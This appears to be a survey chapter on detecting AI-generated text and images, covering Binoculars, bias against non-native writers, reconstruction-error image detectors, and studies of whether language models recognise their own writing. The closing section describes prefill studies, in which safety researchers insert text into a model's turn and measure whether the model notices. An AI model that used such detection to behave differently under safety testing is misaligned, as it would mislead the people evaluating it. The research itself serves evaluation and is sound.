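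Jiang and colleagues tried substituting a generic instruction for the missing prompt. They put "Make this text more formal and professional:" in front of each text and measured how much it raised the text's log-likelihood. This increase separated human from machine text better than the log-likelihood alone. Their detector, SPADE, replaces the instruction with two learned inputs, one that makes machine texts more probable and one that does the same for human texts, and compares how probable a text is after each. Its AUROC was 0.98 on EvoBench and 0.96 on RAID. Unlike Binoculars, it needs labelled examples of both kinds of text.

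Binoculars also does not correct for the sampler. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, it failed on text sampled at high temperature because improbable word choices raise the numerator, while the denominator still reflects the scoring models' ordinary predictions.

### Famous texts

Some human texts score low because the scoring models have memorized them. Hans and colleagues tested 11 well-known passages, and three scored below the 0.901 threshold, so Binoculars classified them as machine-written. The table shows these three, along with two that Binoculars correctly classified as human.

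| Text | Average surprise (nats) | Log cross-perplexity (nats) | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I Have a Dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Machine |
| Passage from the *Cosmos* series | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Machine |
| First chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You", an unreleased Dylan song | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |

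The ratio only partly corrects for memorization. The models' predictions are more certain on memorized text, which lowers the cross-perplexity, but the surprise falls further. Suppose a model gives the next word of a memorized passage a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. The entropy of its prediction is 0.33 nats, while the surprise of the memorized word is only 0.11 nats. A passage that contains the model's most probable word at every step resembles text sampled at a very low temperature, whoever wrote it.

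Hans and colleagues regard this behaviour as consistent with the score's purpose, which is to measure whether a similar model could have produced the text. They note that such a flag may be welcome when searching for plagiarism but harmful when removing machine text from training data. It is plainly an error when used to accuse a person. Someone who quotes a famous document at length may lower their text's score.

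### Non-native writers

A more serious error affects people who write in a second language. The best-known evidence comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues. In March 2023 they ran seven public detectors, including GPTZero and one from OpenAI, on 91 human-written essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 by American eighth-graders. The essays from the forum were for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, compared with 5% of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them, which had lower perplexity than the rest.

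Liang and colleagues suspected that a limited vocabulary made the TOEFL essays too predictable. When they had ChatGPT rewrite the essays with word choices closer to a native speaker's, perplexity rose as predicted, and the average false-positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. Some of the TOEFL writers could therefore have avoided a false accusation by using AI. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, perplexity fell, also as predicted, and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 57%.

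The study was small, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The two groups also differed in task as well as first language, since one was taking a language test and the other was doing schoolwork. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, responded with its own figures, summarized in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The company found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

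Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested the same essays with Plagramme, a newer commercial detector. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, a smaller gap than in 2023. The TOEFL essays were still more predictable under a recent Llama model, with an average surprise of 2.50 against 2.99 for the American essays. But Plagramme's verdicts barely correlated with surprise, so low surprise probably didn't cause its errors.

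Al Ali and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Czech. Essays by 450 learners were more surprising than essays by native schoolchildren (3.48 against 3.19). A small vocabulary lowers surprise and grammatical mistakes raise it, and the mistakes had the larger effect in Czech, where words take many endings. None of the three detectors they tested consistently flagged the learners' essays more often.

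The evidence on whether Binoculars mistakes non-native English for machine text is reassuring but incomplete. Hans and colleagues tested it on essays from a website where learners of English ask for feedback, along with grammar-corrected versions, and it classified 99.67% of each set as human. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used a much larger collection of 135,389 documents by non-native authors, mostly academic papers and application essays, each before and after a native speaker edited it. Because the author and content stay the same, any change in score comes from the language. Editing moved the average Binoculars score by about 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.40 for plain entropy. Among the most heavily edited documents, the Binoculars score moved by 0.23, which is still modest.

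Both studies indicate that Binoculars is not very sensitive to polished grammar. Neither compares non-native writers with native ones, so they can't rule out a gap like the one Liang and colleagues found.

### Why a low score does not identify the model

The formula for the ratio does not include the source model. Binoculars takes all its probabilities from two Falcon models, yet it flagged text from ChatGPT, which is unrelated to Falcon. When Hans and colleagues replaced the Falcon pair with two Llama models, the method detected the same ChatGPT texts about as well. A low score is therefore no evidence that the models used for scoring wrote the text. Hans and colleagues suggest that the method works across models because the models share training data and have nearly identical architectures.

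Identifying a text's source requires features that differ between models, and frontier models can now detect some of these from the text alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave such models a single passage and asked who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English human documents, a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, which is what Binoculars aimed for in 2024. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the developer correctly for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other developers, the tested models were right at most 35% of the time. They usually attributed text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, perhaps because Kimi had learned from Claude's outputs.

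## Reconstruction error: asking a model to regenerate an image or a text

A text detector can compute surprise directly from a language model's probabilities. Image generators seldom provide a probability for a finished picture, so many image detectors ask a generator to reproduce the picture, then measure how much the copy differs from the original. This difference is called the reconstruction error. It should be almost zero for a picture that the generator made and larger for a photograph.

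### Projection onto the images a model can make

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, explain the idea geometrically. An image of 256 × 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a point in a space of 196,608 dimensions. The images that a given generator can make occupy only part of this space. Regenerating an image x projects it onto that part, which roughly means moving it to the nearest point there, and adds a small error:

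R(x) = Π(x) + δ(x)

R(x) is the regenerated version of an image x, Π(x) is the projection of x, meaning the nearest image that the generator can make, and δ(x) is the error that the regeneration process introduces. If the generator made x, then Π(x) equals x and the reconstruction error is |δ(x)|. For a photograph, the error is |x − Π(x) − δ(x)|, which also includes the distance between the photograph and Π(x).

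Most of these detectors use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image remains. One sampling method, DDIM, uses no randomness after the start, so each noise pattern leads to exactly one image. The steps can also run backwards, from an image to an approximation of its noise. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion run these steps on a compressed version of the image. They use a pair of networks called an autoencoder, in which the encoder compresses an image and the decoder turns the result back into pixels.

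### DIRE: from image to noise and back

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, test an image in four steps:

1. Run a diffusion model backwards for 20 steps to turn the image into noise.
2. Run it forwards for 20 steps to regenerate an image from that noise.
3. Subtract one image from the other, pixel by pixel, and keep the absolute values.
4. Give this difference image to a classifier trained on difference images from real and generated pictures.

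The last step means that DIRE, unlike DetectGPT, needs labelled examples.

The main test used pictures of bedrooms. ADM, a diffusion model from 2021, reconstructed the images, and the classifier was trained on 40,000 photographs and 40,000 ADM images. Its accuracy averaged 99.9% across eight generators, seven of them absent from the training set. The best competing detector trained on the same pictures averaged 91.6%. On pictures of everyday objects, DIRE's accuracy was 90% for ADM and 97% for Stable Diffusion. Blurring the images or compressing them as JPEGs had no measurable effect.

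DIRE also reached 99.9% on bedrooms from StyleGAN, which is hard to explain by projection. StyleGAN is not a diffusion model, and there is no obvious reason for its images to lie among those that ADM can make.

### Did file formats inflate the results?

Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, could not reproduce DIRE's reported accuracy. They ran DIRE's public code and pretrained classifier on images from seven generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. Average precision was between 0.46 and 0.51, where guessing scores 0.5 if half the images are generated. At a false-positive rate of 5%, DIRE detected none of the generated images. At its standard threshold, it labelled almost all images, including real ones, as generated.

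After inspecting the code, data and models, Ricker and colleagues suspected that the training set stored the difference images of real pictures as JPEGs and those of generated pictures as PNGs, a lossless format. A classifier could then tell the two groups apart by their compression traces. It would also label any uncompressed difference image as generated, which is what they observed.

Later work partly supports the suspicion. Qi and colleagues used JPEGs for real pictures and PNGs for generated ones, which they describe as the original DIRE set-up. Their own detector, which combines DIRE's difference images with a second signal, was 100% accurate on pictures from five newer generators. When they retrained it on PNG files only, its accuracy on PNG test images fell to 94%. They did not repeat this test for DIRE itself. File formats therefore probably explain some of the near-perfect results,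 but the 94% suggests that reconstruction error also helps distinguish generated pictures from real ones.

The same mismatch affects GenImage, a widely used benchmark of 2.7 million images that combines photographs with the output of eight generators. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve a reconstruction detector on GenImage. The paper traces this implausible result to the file formats. After a correction for the formats, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.95 on images from the generator GLIDE and 0.70 on those from ADM.

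### AEROBLADE: using only the autoencoder

The method that Ricker and colleagues propose, AEROBLADE, needs neither the diffusion process nor a trained classifier. It passes an image x through a latent diffusion model's encoder E and decoder D and measures the distance d between the original and the result:

error(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

AEROBLADE treats an error below a threshold as a sign that the image was generated. It measures the error with LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to the original image and its reconstruction. Ricker and colleagues got the best results from one of the network's early layers, which respond to fine texture. Plain pixel differences worked much worse, with an average precision between 0.53 and 0.89 depending on the generator. With several candidate generators, AEROBLADE tries each one's autoencoder and keeps the smallest error.

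The test set had 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from each of seven models: three versions of Stable Diffusion, three of Midjourney, and Kandinsky 2.1. AEROBLADE's average precision across the seven was 0.992. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected between 96% and 99.9% of each model's images. Only one other detector, a classifier trained on 400,000 images, did better, and the difference was slight. Midjourney keeps its autoencoder private, but the one from Stable Diffusion 2 worked almost perfectly on Midjourney's images, which suggests that the two autoencoders are similar.

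AEROBLADE can also help identify which model made an image by finding the autoencoder that reconstructs it with the smallest error. In the test, every Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky image had its smallest error with the right autoencoder. But AEROBLADE can't tell Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 apart, because they share an autoencoder. It would also attribute nearly all Midjourney images to Stable Diffusion 2. Detection itself can fail if the right autoencoder is missing. With only Kandinsky's autoencoder, average precision on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was 0.55.

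The method works best on detailed pictures and has trouble with simple ones such as logos. Autoencoders reproduce plain areas accurately whether or not a model made them, but as detail increases, the error rises much more in photographs than in generated images. A map of the error across a photograph can help locate a region that someone has replaced with generated content.

Ricker and colleagues also tried adding diffusion steps to the reconstruction. One or two extra steps made almost no difference, and more made detection worse. The extra steps probably increase δ(x) without making photographs easier to distinguish from generated images.

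### LaRE²: a single denoising step

*LaRE²* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2024) keeps the diffusion model but uses it for only one step. It compresses the image with the autoencoder, adds known random noise, and has the diffusion model predict that noise. The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the added and predicted noise, averaged over four draws of noise. This error was eight times as fast to compute as DIRE's.

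This quantity is also the loss that a diffusion model minimizes in training, which links it to likelihood. A suitably weighted sum of the loss over all noise levels gives an upper bound on the surprise of an image, apart from terms that don't depend on the network. LaRE² computes the loss at only one noise level, so it only roughly corresponds to the surprise that text detectors use. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) comes closer to likelihood by using a lossless image compressor as a model of real photographs. Generated images fit this model poorly. The method's accuracy was about the same whether or not the real images had been JPEGs.

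On GenImage, researchers usually train a detector on one generator's images, test it on all eight generators, and average the results over the eight choices of training generator. LaRE² scored 79.1% on this test and DIRE 67.2%. LaRE²'s accuracy comes largely from combining the reconstruction error with the image. In a smaller comparison, a classifier that received only the error was right 66% of the time, and one that received only the image 73%. Using the error to direct the classifier's attention within the image raised accuracy to 84.5%.

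### Why the gap shrinks

As a generator improves, the images it can make come closer to real photographs, so x − Π(x) shrinks. The process error δ(x) then makes up most of the reconstruction error for both real and generated images. If a model could reproduce every photograph perfectly, its reconstruction error could not distinguish photographs from its own outputs.

Qi and colleagues try to remove δ(x) by regenerating the image twice. Let x′ be the first reconstruction and x″ the reconstruction of x′. Their difference-in-difference score is

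Δ²(x) = |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|

Since x′ came from the generator, regenerating it should introduce only the process error. If this error is about the same both times, the subtraction cancels it. Suppose that at some pixel a photograph lies 2 units from the generator's images and the process error is 10. The first reconstruction differs from the photograph by |2 − 10| = 8 and the second from the first by 10, so the score is −2. A generated image with a process error of 8 also has a first difference of 8, but its second is 8 as well, so its score is 0. DIRE would see the same value at both pixels. (These numbers are invented.)

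The method uses one classifier for the first difference and another for the score above. It labels an image as real only if both classifiers do. The table shows average accuracy across three collections of test images.

| Generated images used for training | DIRE | Difference-in-difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 from ADM | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 from Kandinsky 3 | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| 10,000 from Stable Diffusion XL | 94.8% | 96.4% |

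Qi and colleagues describe the gains in the last two rows as improvements of 20% to 30%, which is the share of DIRE's mistakes that their method avoids. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. Because these tests kept the JPEG and PNG mismatch, the advantage over DIRE could be larger or smaller without it. The second reconstruction raises the time per image from 1.35 to 2.46 seconds.

The subtraction helps only when the gap is small. In a smaller experiment on bedroom images that ADM had both generated and reconstructed, a classifier using only the new score was right 69% of the time, compared with 84% for DIRE. On bedroom images generated by another diffusion model, PNDM, the new score reached 81.5% and DIRE 67.5%.

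The projection account also assumes that the image came from the model reconstructing it. In most of these tests, ADM instead reconstructed images from much newer generators. A Kandinsky 3 image may lie outside the set of images ADM can make, just as a photograph does. Reconstruction error can therefore also fail for a reason unrelated to how realistic the image is.

*FIRE* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) focuses instead on the details that are hardest to regenerate. An image's low frequencies contain its broad areas of colour, and its high frequencies contain edges and noise. Chu and colleagues observed that the reconstruction errors of photographs look most like the frequencies in between. FIRE filters this middle band out of the image and gives a classifier the reconstruction errors from before and after filtering. The error should fall more for a photograph, because filtering removes detail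 that the generator could not reproduce. On five newer generators, FIRE had an average AUROC of 0.72 or 0.78, depending on the training images, compared with 0.50 to 0.53 for DIRE and AEROBLADE.

### FIND: detection without reconstruction

In *FIND*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose that reconstruction error measures how well a mixture of Gaussian distributions, or bell curves, fits the statistics of images. They model real images as a sum of a very large number of Gaussians. They argue that generated images need far fewer because a diffusion model produces them in a limited number of Gaussian steps, so a mixture with few components fits them better than it fits real images.

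Adding random noise to photographs should make them easier to fit in the same way. Noise with variance σₙ² raises each Gaussian's variance from σ² to σ² + σₙ², so neighbouring curves widen and merge. In one illustration, Li and colleagues fit two Gaussians to a curve made of three. Widening the three reduced the mean squared error of the fit from 0.00039 to 0.00008.

FIND applies this idea only in training. Li and colleagues add noise to the real images, label the noisy copies as generated, and train an ordinary classifier on them along with the original real and generated images. Because a photograph and its noisy copy show the same scene, the classifier can't separate them by subject. At test time the classifier processes each image once, which takes 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 50 for LaRE² and 152 for DIRE.

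FIND scored 88.4% accuracy on GenImage, about nine points above LaRE². Much of the lead comes from a larger network, since FIND scored 80.1% with the same type of network as LaRE². The noisy photographs added almost eight points, since the larger network scored 80.6% without them. Adding noise to the generated images instead lowered accuracy to 75.0%.

These results show that noisy photographs are useful training examples, but not that the Gaussian explanation is right. Li and colleagues report no test with matched file formats, although GenImage's photographs are JPEGs. Strong noise hides compression traces, so labelling noisy photographs as generated could teach the classifier to treat those traces as a sign of a real photograph. FIND also loses the ability to trace an image to a particular generator, because its test doesn't use one.

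### Unknown generators, compression and resizing

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested DIRE and AEROBLADE on more recent generators, including GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana. The detectors' accuracies appear below with those from two earlier comparisons. Guessing would score 50%.

| Images tested | Tested by | DIRE | AEROBLADE |
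|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE's original test collection | Chu and colleagues | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Bedrooms from the same collection | Qi and colleagues | 99.3% | 51.9% |
| Five newer generators | Chu and colleagues | 49.8% | 50.6% |
| Five newer generators | Qi and colleagues | 99.8% | 55.6% |
| Eleven image sets, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Yao and colleagues | 76.4% | 83.5% |
| Eight recent generators, 512 × 512 pixels | Yao and colleagues | 73.4% and 81.2% | 62.5% and 61.6% |

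The last row has two figures because the benchmark has two parts, one focused on pixel-level traces and the other on implausible content.

DIRE's results on the newer generators are inconsistent. Chu and colleagues and Qi and colleagues each trained it on 10,000 photographs from the same web collection and 10,000 images from Kandinsky 3, and they shared three of their five test generators. One group found that DIRE did no better than guessing, while the other found it almost perfect. A mismatch in file format between the photographs and the generated images is a plausible cause. Chu and colleagues randomly compressed and blurred their training images and added noise to them, which would hide format traces, while Qi and colleagues left the mismatch in place. Neither group tested this explanation for DIRE.

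Resizing may explain some of AEROBLADE's failures. The method depends on fine texture, and shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels. AEROBLADE did fairly well when Yao and colleagues cropped images to 1,024 pixels without shrinking them, and worse at 512 pixels, although the generators also differed. Even at the larger size, its accuracy on Stable Diffusion XL was only 48%, perhaps because AEROBLADE's standard set of autoencoders does not include the one that model uses.

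Ordinary editing also lowers the accuracy of AEROBLADE. On images from Stable Diffusion 3, Yao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 84% before editing, 77% after mild JPEG compression, 66% after added noise and 50% after rotation. DIRE, which they trained on images from the same generator, stayed above 95% in every case. The difference-in-difference detector was less stable once Qi and colleagues removed the format mismatch from its training. Stronger JPEG compression lowered its accuracy from 94% to 83% or 75%, depending on the training images.

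Regenerating the image no longer gives the best results on recent generators. Yao and colleagues' detector, which is built on a vision-language model and does not reconstruct the image, averaged 94% and 98% on the two parts of the benchmark with eight recent generators.

### Regenerating a text from its opening

A language model can write a passage again, but it can't recover the random numbers that produced the original. DNA-GPT, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, cuts a text in two, gives the opening to the suspected model and has it write several new endings. If the model wrote the text, the new endings should share more phrases with the original ending. The score counts shared runs of consecutive words and gives longer runs more weight. The opening also supplies some of the context that the missing prompt would have provided.

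Counting shared phrases gives an estimate of likelihood without access to the model's probabilities. The chance that a new ending repeats a given run of words in the same place is the probability that the model assigns to that run. In the three-word example from the first section, the probability that a new draw matches a word the model wrote is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, compared with 0.33 for a word from a writer who uses all three equally often. If the positions were independent, four matches in a row would happen 8.5% of the time for the model's text and 1.2% for the writer's.

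This difference exists even at temperature 1, where excess surprise gives no signal. But the phrase count doesn't correct for how predictable a text is, so a standard software licence could again look machine-written.

When probabilities are available, a second version of DNA-GPT does make this correction. It subtracts the average log-likelihood of the new endings from the log-likelihood of the original ending, all computed given the same opening. This difference estimates the negative of excess surprise for the whole ending. Fast-DetectGPT computes a similar quantity but keeps the original words before each position, whereas DNA-GPT's new endings can diverge from the original text. Like excess surprise, DNA-GPT's score averages zero for the model's own text if the sampler runs at temperature 1 and the detector has the full context.

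### Counting the changes in a rewrite

Raidar, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closer to the projection used for images. It prompts a language model to rewrite a passage and measures how much the model edits it. Models tend to change machine-written text less than human text. A small classifier, trained on examples of both, uses these measurements to predict whether a person or a machine wrote the passage. Raidar needs only the model's written output, so it works with closed models.

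The number of edits is only loosely related to likelihood. If a passage is already near a peak of the model's log-likelihood, as DetectGPT assumes for machine text, few small changes would make it more probable. But a model asked to rewrite a passage does not search for the most probable wording, and the number of edits can vary with the instruction. The rewriting model also doesn't have to be the one that wrote the passage, so a small number of edits suggests that it was written by some model, not necessarily by the one rewriting it.

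Qi and colleagues suggest that their difference-in-difference idea could extend to text, but they did not test this. It could be applied to Raidar by having the model rewrite its own rewrite and subtracting the second edit count from the first, to cancel out the edits the model would make to almost any passage.

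## Asking a model whether it wrote a text

The simplest way to use a model to detect its own text is to ask it whether it wrote the text. Like Raidar, this method works with closed models, but it tests whether one particular model wrote the text. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize its own text self-recognition. Their results range from outright failure to near-perfect accuracy, partly because they ask in different ways.

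The question has four main formats. The model may choose which of two texts it wrote, judge whether it wrote a single text, or name the author from a list. It may also judge whether it wrote the earlier turns attributed to it in a conversation.

A score in one format is hard to compare with a score in another. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, offer a simple account that helps. They suppose that a model scores each text for how much it resembles its own writing and picks the highest. Other authors' texts get scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's own texts get scores with mean X and the same spread. The chance of picking correctly from two is then Φ(X/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The account extends to single texts if the model answers "yes" whenever the score exceeds a threshold. With X = 0.74, the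 same ability gives these results:

| Format | Guessing | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Picking its own text from two | 50% | 70% |
| Picking its own text from five | 20% | 41% |
| Picking its own text from ten | 10% | 26% |
| Judging one text, best threshold | 50% | 64% |
| Judging one text, cautious threshold | 50% | 54% |

The last two rows give balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on its own texts and on texts by others. The cautious model, with a threshold of 2, labels only 10% of its own texts and 2% of the others as its own.

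### Picking the better answer

Davidson and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Each model wrote "security questions", like those a bank uses to identify a customer, whose answers were supposed to help it recognize itself. All ten models then answered the questions without being told what they were for. After removing answers that named a model or a company, the researchers asked each model to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The models made more than 45,000 of these choices in total.

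When Davidson and colleagues asked models which of two answers they had written, some picked their own more than half the time. Others did so well below half the time, which guessing would not produce, so they could tell the answers apart but chose the wrong one. Weaker models tended to choose the answers of stronger models, and stronger models chose their own. The resulting ranking of models resembled public leaderboards, except for GPT-4. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers instead asked which answer the models preferred. They conclude that the models were picking the answer they rated best, and they found no consistent self-recognition.

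The models' choices also depended on the order of the answers. Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and the smaller Llama 3 favoured the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position bias between two answers but favoured later ones when there were three or five. A few questions let a model find its own answer more than 90% of the time, usually because of a refusal, unusual formatting or a stock opening, such as the compliments the larger Llama 3 often began with, but no question worked that well for every model.

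### One text at a time

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all the texts one by one in two separate tasks. In the first, it answered whether it had written the text, and in the second, it named the author from a list of the ten models.

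Only a tenth of the texts came from the model doing the judging, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, and none did better than 90%.

However, a model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognize its own texts. Suppose a model claims 40 of its own 100 texts and 180 of the other 900. It is twice as likely to claim a text it wrote as one it didn't, but its accuracy is only 76%. Its balanced accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for a model that always answers "no". Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of claims that were correct with the share of its own texts that the model claimed. Every model they tested had an F1 below 30%. The model in this example would have an F1 of 25%, so these results rule out strong recognition but not weak recognition.

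Much of the variation came from how readily a model said "yes". DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of them. In one case GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that it leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues add that developers may have trained some commercial models not to recognize themselves.

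The models did no better at naming the author, getting it right 10 to 11% of the time, against 10% by chance. On the long texts, 97.7% of their guesses went to the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. In their written reasoning, four models often linked good writing with a few "top-tier" families, so the preference for the best answer that Davidson and colleagues found may have affected these guesses too.

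Most of the models named the right family when asked who they were. The exception was GLM, which called itself Claude half the time. But GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name because its training data predated its release. It also attributed a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely", which Gemini used far more often than Claude did.

### Why a pair is easier

*Cognitive Surgery* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models have the information needed to judge whether they wrote a text shown on its own, but lose it when they answer. The three open models it studied, each with 8 billion parameters, averaged between 39% and 49% accuracy on single texts. Inside one of them, Qwen3-8B, the representations of Qwen's own texts, ChatGPT's texts and human texts formed separate clusters. The paper proposes that these differences disappear when the model converts its final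 internal state into probabilities for the next word, in this case "yes" or "no".

Their remedy bypasses that step. They use labelled texts to find the main directions in which the model's internal representations vary, with one set of directions for the model's own texts and one for another author's. They assign a new text to whichever set captures more of its representation, then edit the model's internal state so that it gives the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

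This is good evidence that a model's internal state contains information about who wrote a text. It is weaker evidence of self-recognition, because the method used labels that identified the model's own texts. Presumably the same procedure could train Qwen to claim ChatGPT's texts instead. A likelier reason that pairs are easier than single texts is that a model can compare the two texts directly, while a single text requires a threshold, which many models set badly. The loss of information doesn't explain the difference, because a model choosing between two texts also has to reduce its internal state to a one-word answer.

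### Separating recognition from quality

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, compared the formats directly. They had 21 models judge summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions, and code. The texts appeared either as quotations in the user's message or as the model's own earlier turns. Models did better against weaker opponents and often fell below 50% against stronger ones. To separate this effect from recognition, St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, to estimate each model's accuracy against an equally rated opponent:

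| Model | Pair, quoted | Single text, quoted | Pair, as own turns | Single text, as own turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% | 72% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 52% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% | 51% | 51% |
| Average of all models tested | 60% | 54% | 60% | 52% |

The averages for the last two columns come from about half as many models. Single texts were harder on average, but GPT-4.1 was an exception when the text was a quotation.

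Many of the conflicting results are compatible. Panickssery and colleagues reported early on that GPT-4 could recognize its own text, while Bai and colleagues found almost no recognition in later models. But models recognize their own text more easily in pairs than in single texts, and a strong model can do well on pairs just by choosing the better text. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy of 60% on single texts is also consistent with its poor result in Bai and colleagues' test, where a model with that balanced accuracy could easily score below 90%.

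St. Amand and colleagues, who disagree with Davidson and colleagues about whether models can recognize their own text at all once quality is equal, found that most can, though usually only a little. Their evidence isn't conclusive, since two models with the same overall rating may still write answers of different quality on a given task. The study also did not control for length, and Ackerman and Panickssery had found that one Llama model did worse on pairs of equal length. However, three models that St. Amand and colleagues trained to recognize their own text in one format generally improved in the others, which supports a real ability.

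### Naming the developer in late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at naming a text's author, even without a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 developers.

| Model asked | Right developer, all texts | Right developer, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right exact model, all texts |
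|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60% | 99.8% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 98% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45% | 98% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23% | 59% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11% | 29% | 0% |

The newer models are better at identifying a text's source. They had an easier task, naming the developer rather than the exact model as in Bai and colleagues' test, but that doesn't explain the whole improvement. In a small check, Bai and colleagues saw no gain when models had to name only the family. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek still show the old bias, mostly answering OpenAI or Anthropic.

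The models recognized style more than they recognized themselves. Gemini 4 Argon did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on texts from the three large developers combined, so neither can have had much of an advantage on its own developer's texts. Their explanations cite habits such as GPT leaving out the comma before "and" in a list and Claude putting spaces around dashes.

Even the best models seldom named the exact model that wrote a text, and they did better on models that had been public longer. Fable 5.2 was right on 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but on only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer instead. This is probably because people publish labelled samples of a model's writing only after its release, too late to be in its own training data. A model may therefore be better at recognizing its predecessors'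 style than its own.

### Finding text that someone else inserted

In some tests the model has to find foreign text within its own. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had a model write a story, had the same or another model change part of it, and then asked the first model which part had changed. Across 36,000 stories, six frontier models did better than chance, but accuracy varied a lot between pairs of models. Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find. The rest of the story gives the model a sample of its own writing to compare with, which it doesn't have in a test with a single text.

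Prefill, which is text that someone else inserts into a model's turn, raises a similar problem. Safety researchers use it, for example, to make it appear that a model has begun a harmful plan, and then check whether the model continues. If the model detects the insertion, its response may not show how it would behave if it had begun the plan itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models detect prefill.

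A model might reject a harmful insertion for its content alone, so Wang and colleagues used 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept those that a model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text in favour of the other option, in one of three places:

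- **Reasoning.** A few sentences of reasoning lean towards the other option and stop mid-sentence. For closed models that do not accept inserted reasoning, this text goes into the visible answer, after a tag that marks the start of reasoning.
- **Direct answer.** The first 25 words or so of an answer commit to the other option, and the model has to continue from there.
- **Earlier turn.** A complete earlier answer chooses the other option, and the user then asks for one final answer.

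Researchers inserted text into Opus 4.5's reasoning, direct answers and earlier turns, then asked it whether any of its earlier text was an insertion, without letting it reason before answering. It detected 34% of the insertions in its reasoning, 35% of those in direct answers and 9% of those in earlier turns. It never flagged its own text. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of insertions it detected and the share of its own text it left unflagged, was therefore between 55% and 68%, although it caught at most about a third of the insertions.

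Opus 4.5 had written these insertions itself, in a separate context where the prompt told it which side to argue. A perfect test of which model wrote the text would attribute them to Opus 4.5, but the right answer in the prefill study was "not me", because the question was what the model had produced in this conversation. Since the study doesn't measure whether a model can recognize its own writing in general, it doesn't contradict the poor results on single texts.

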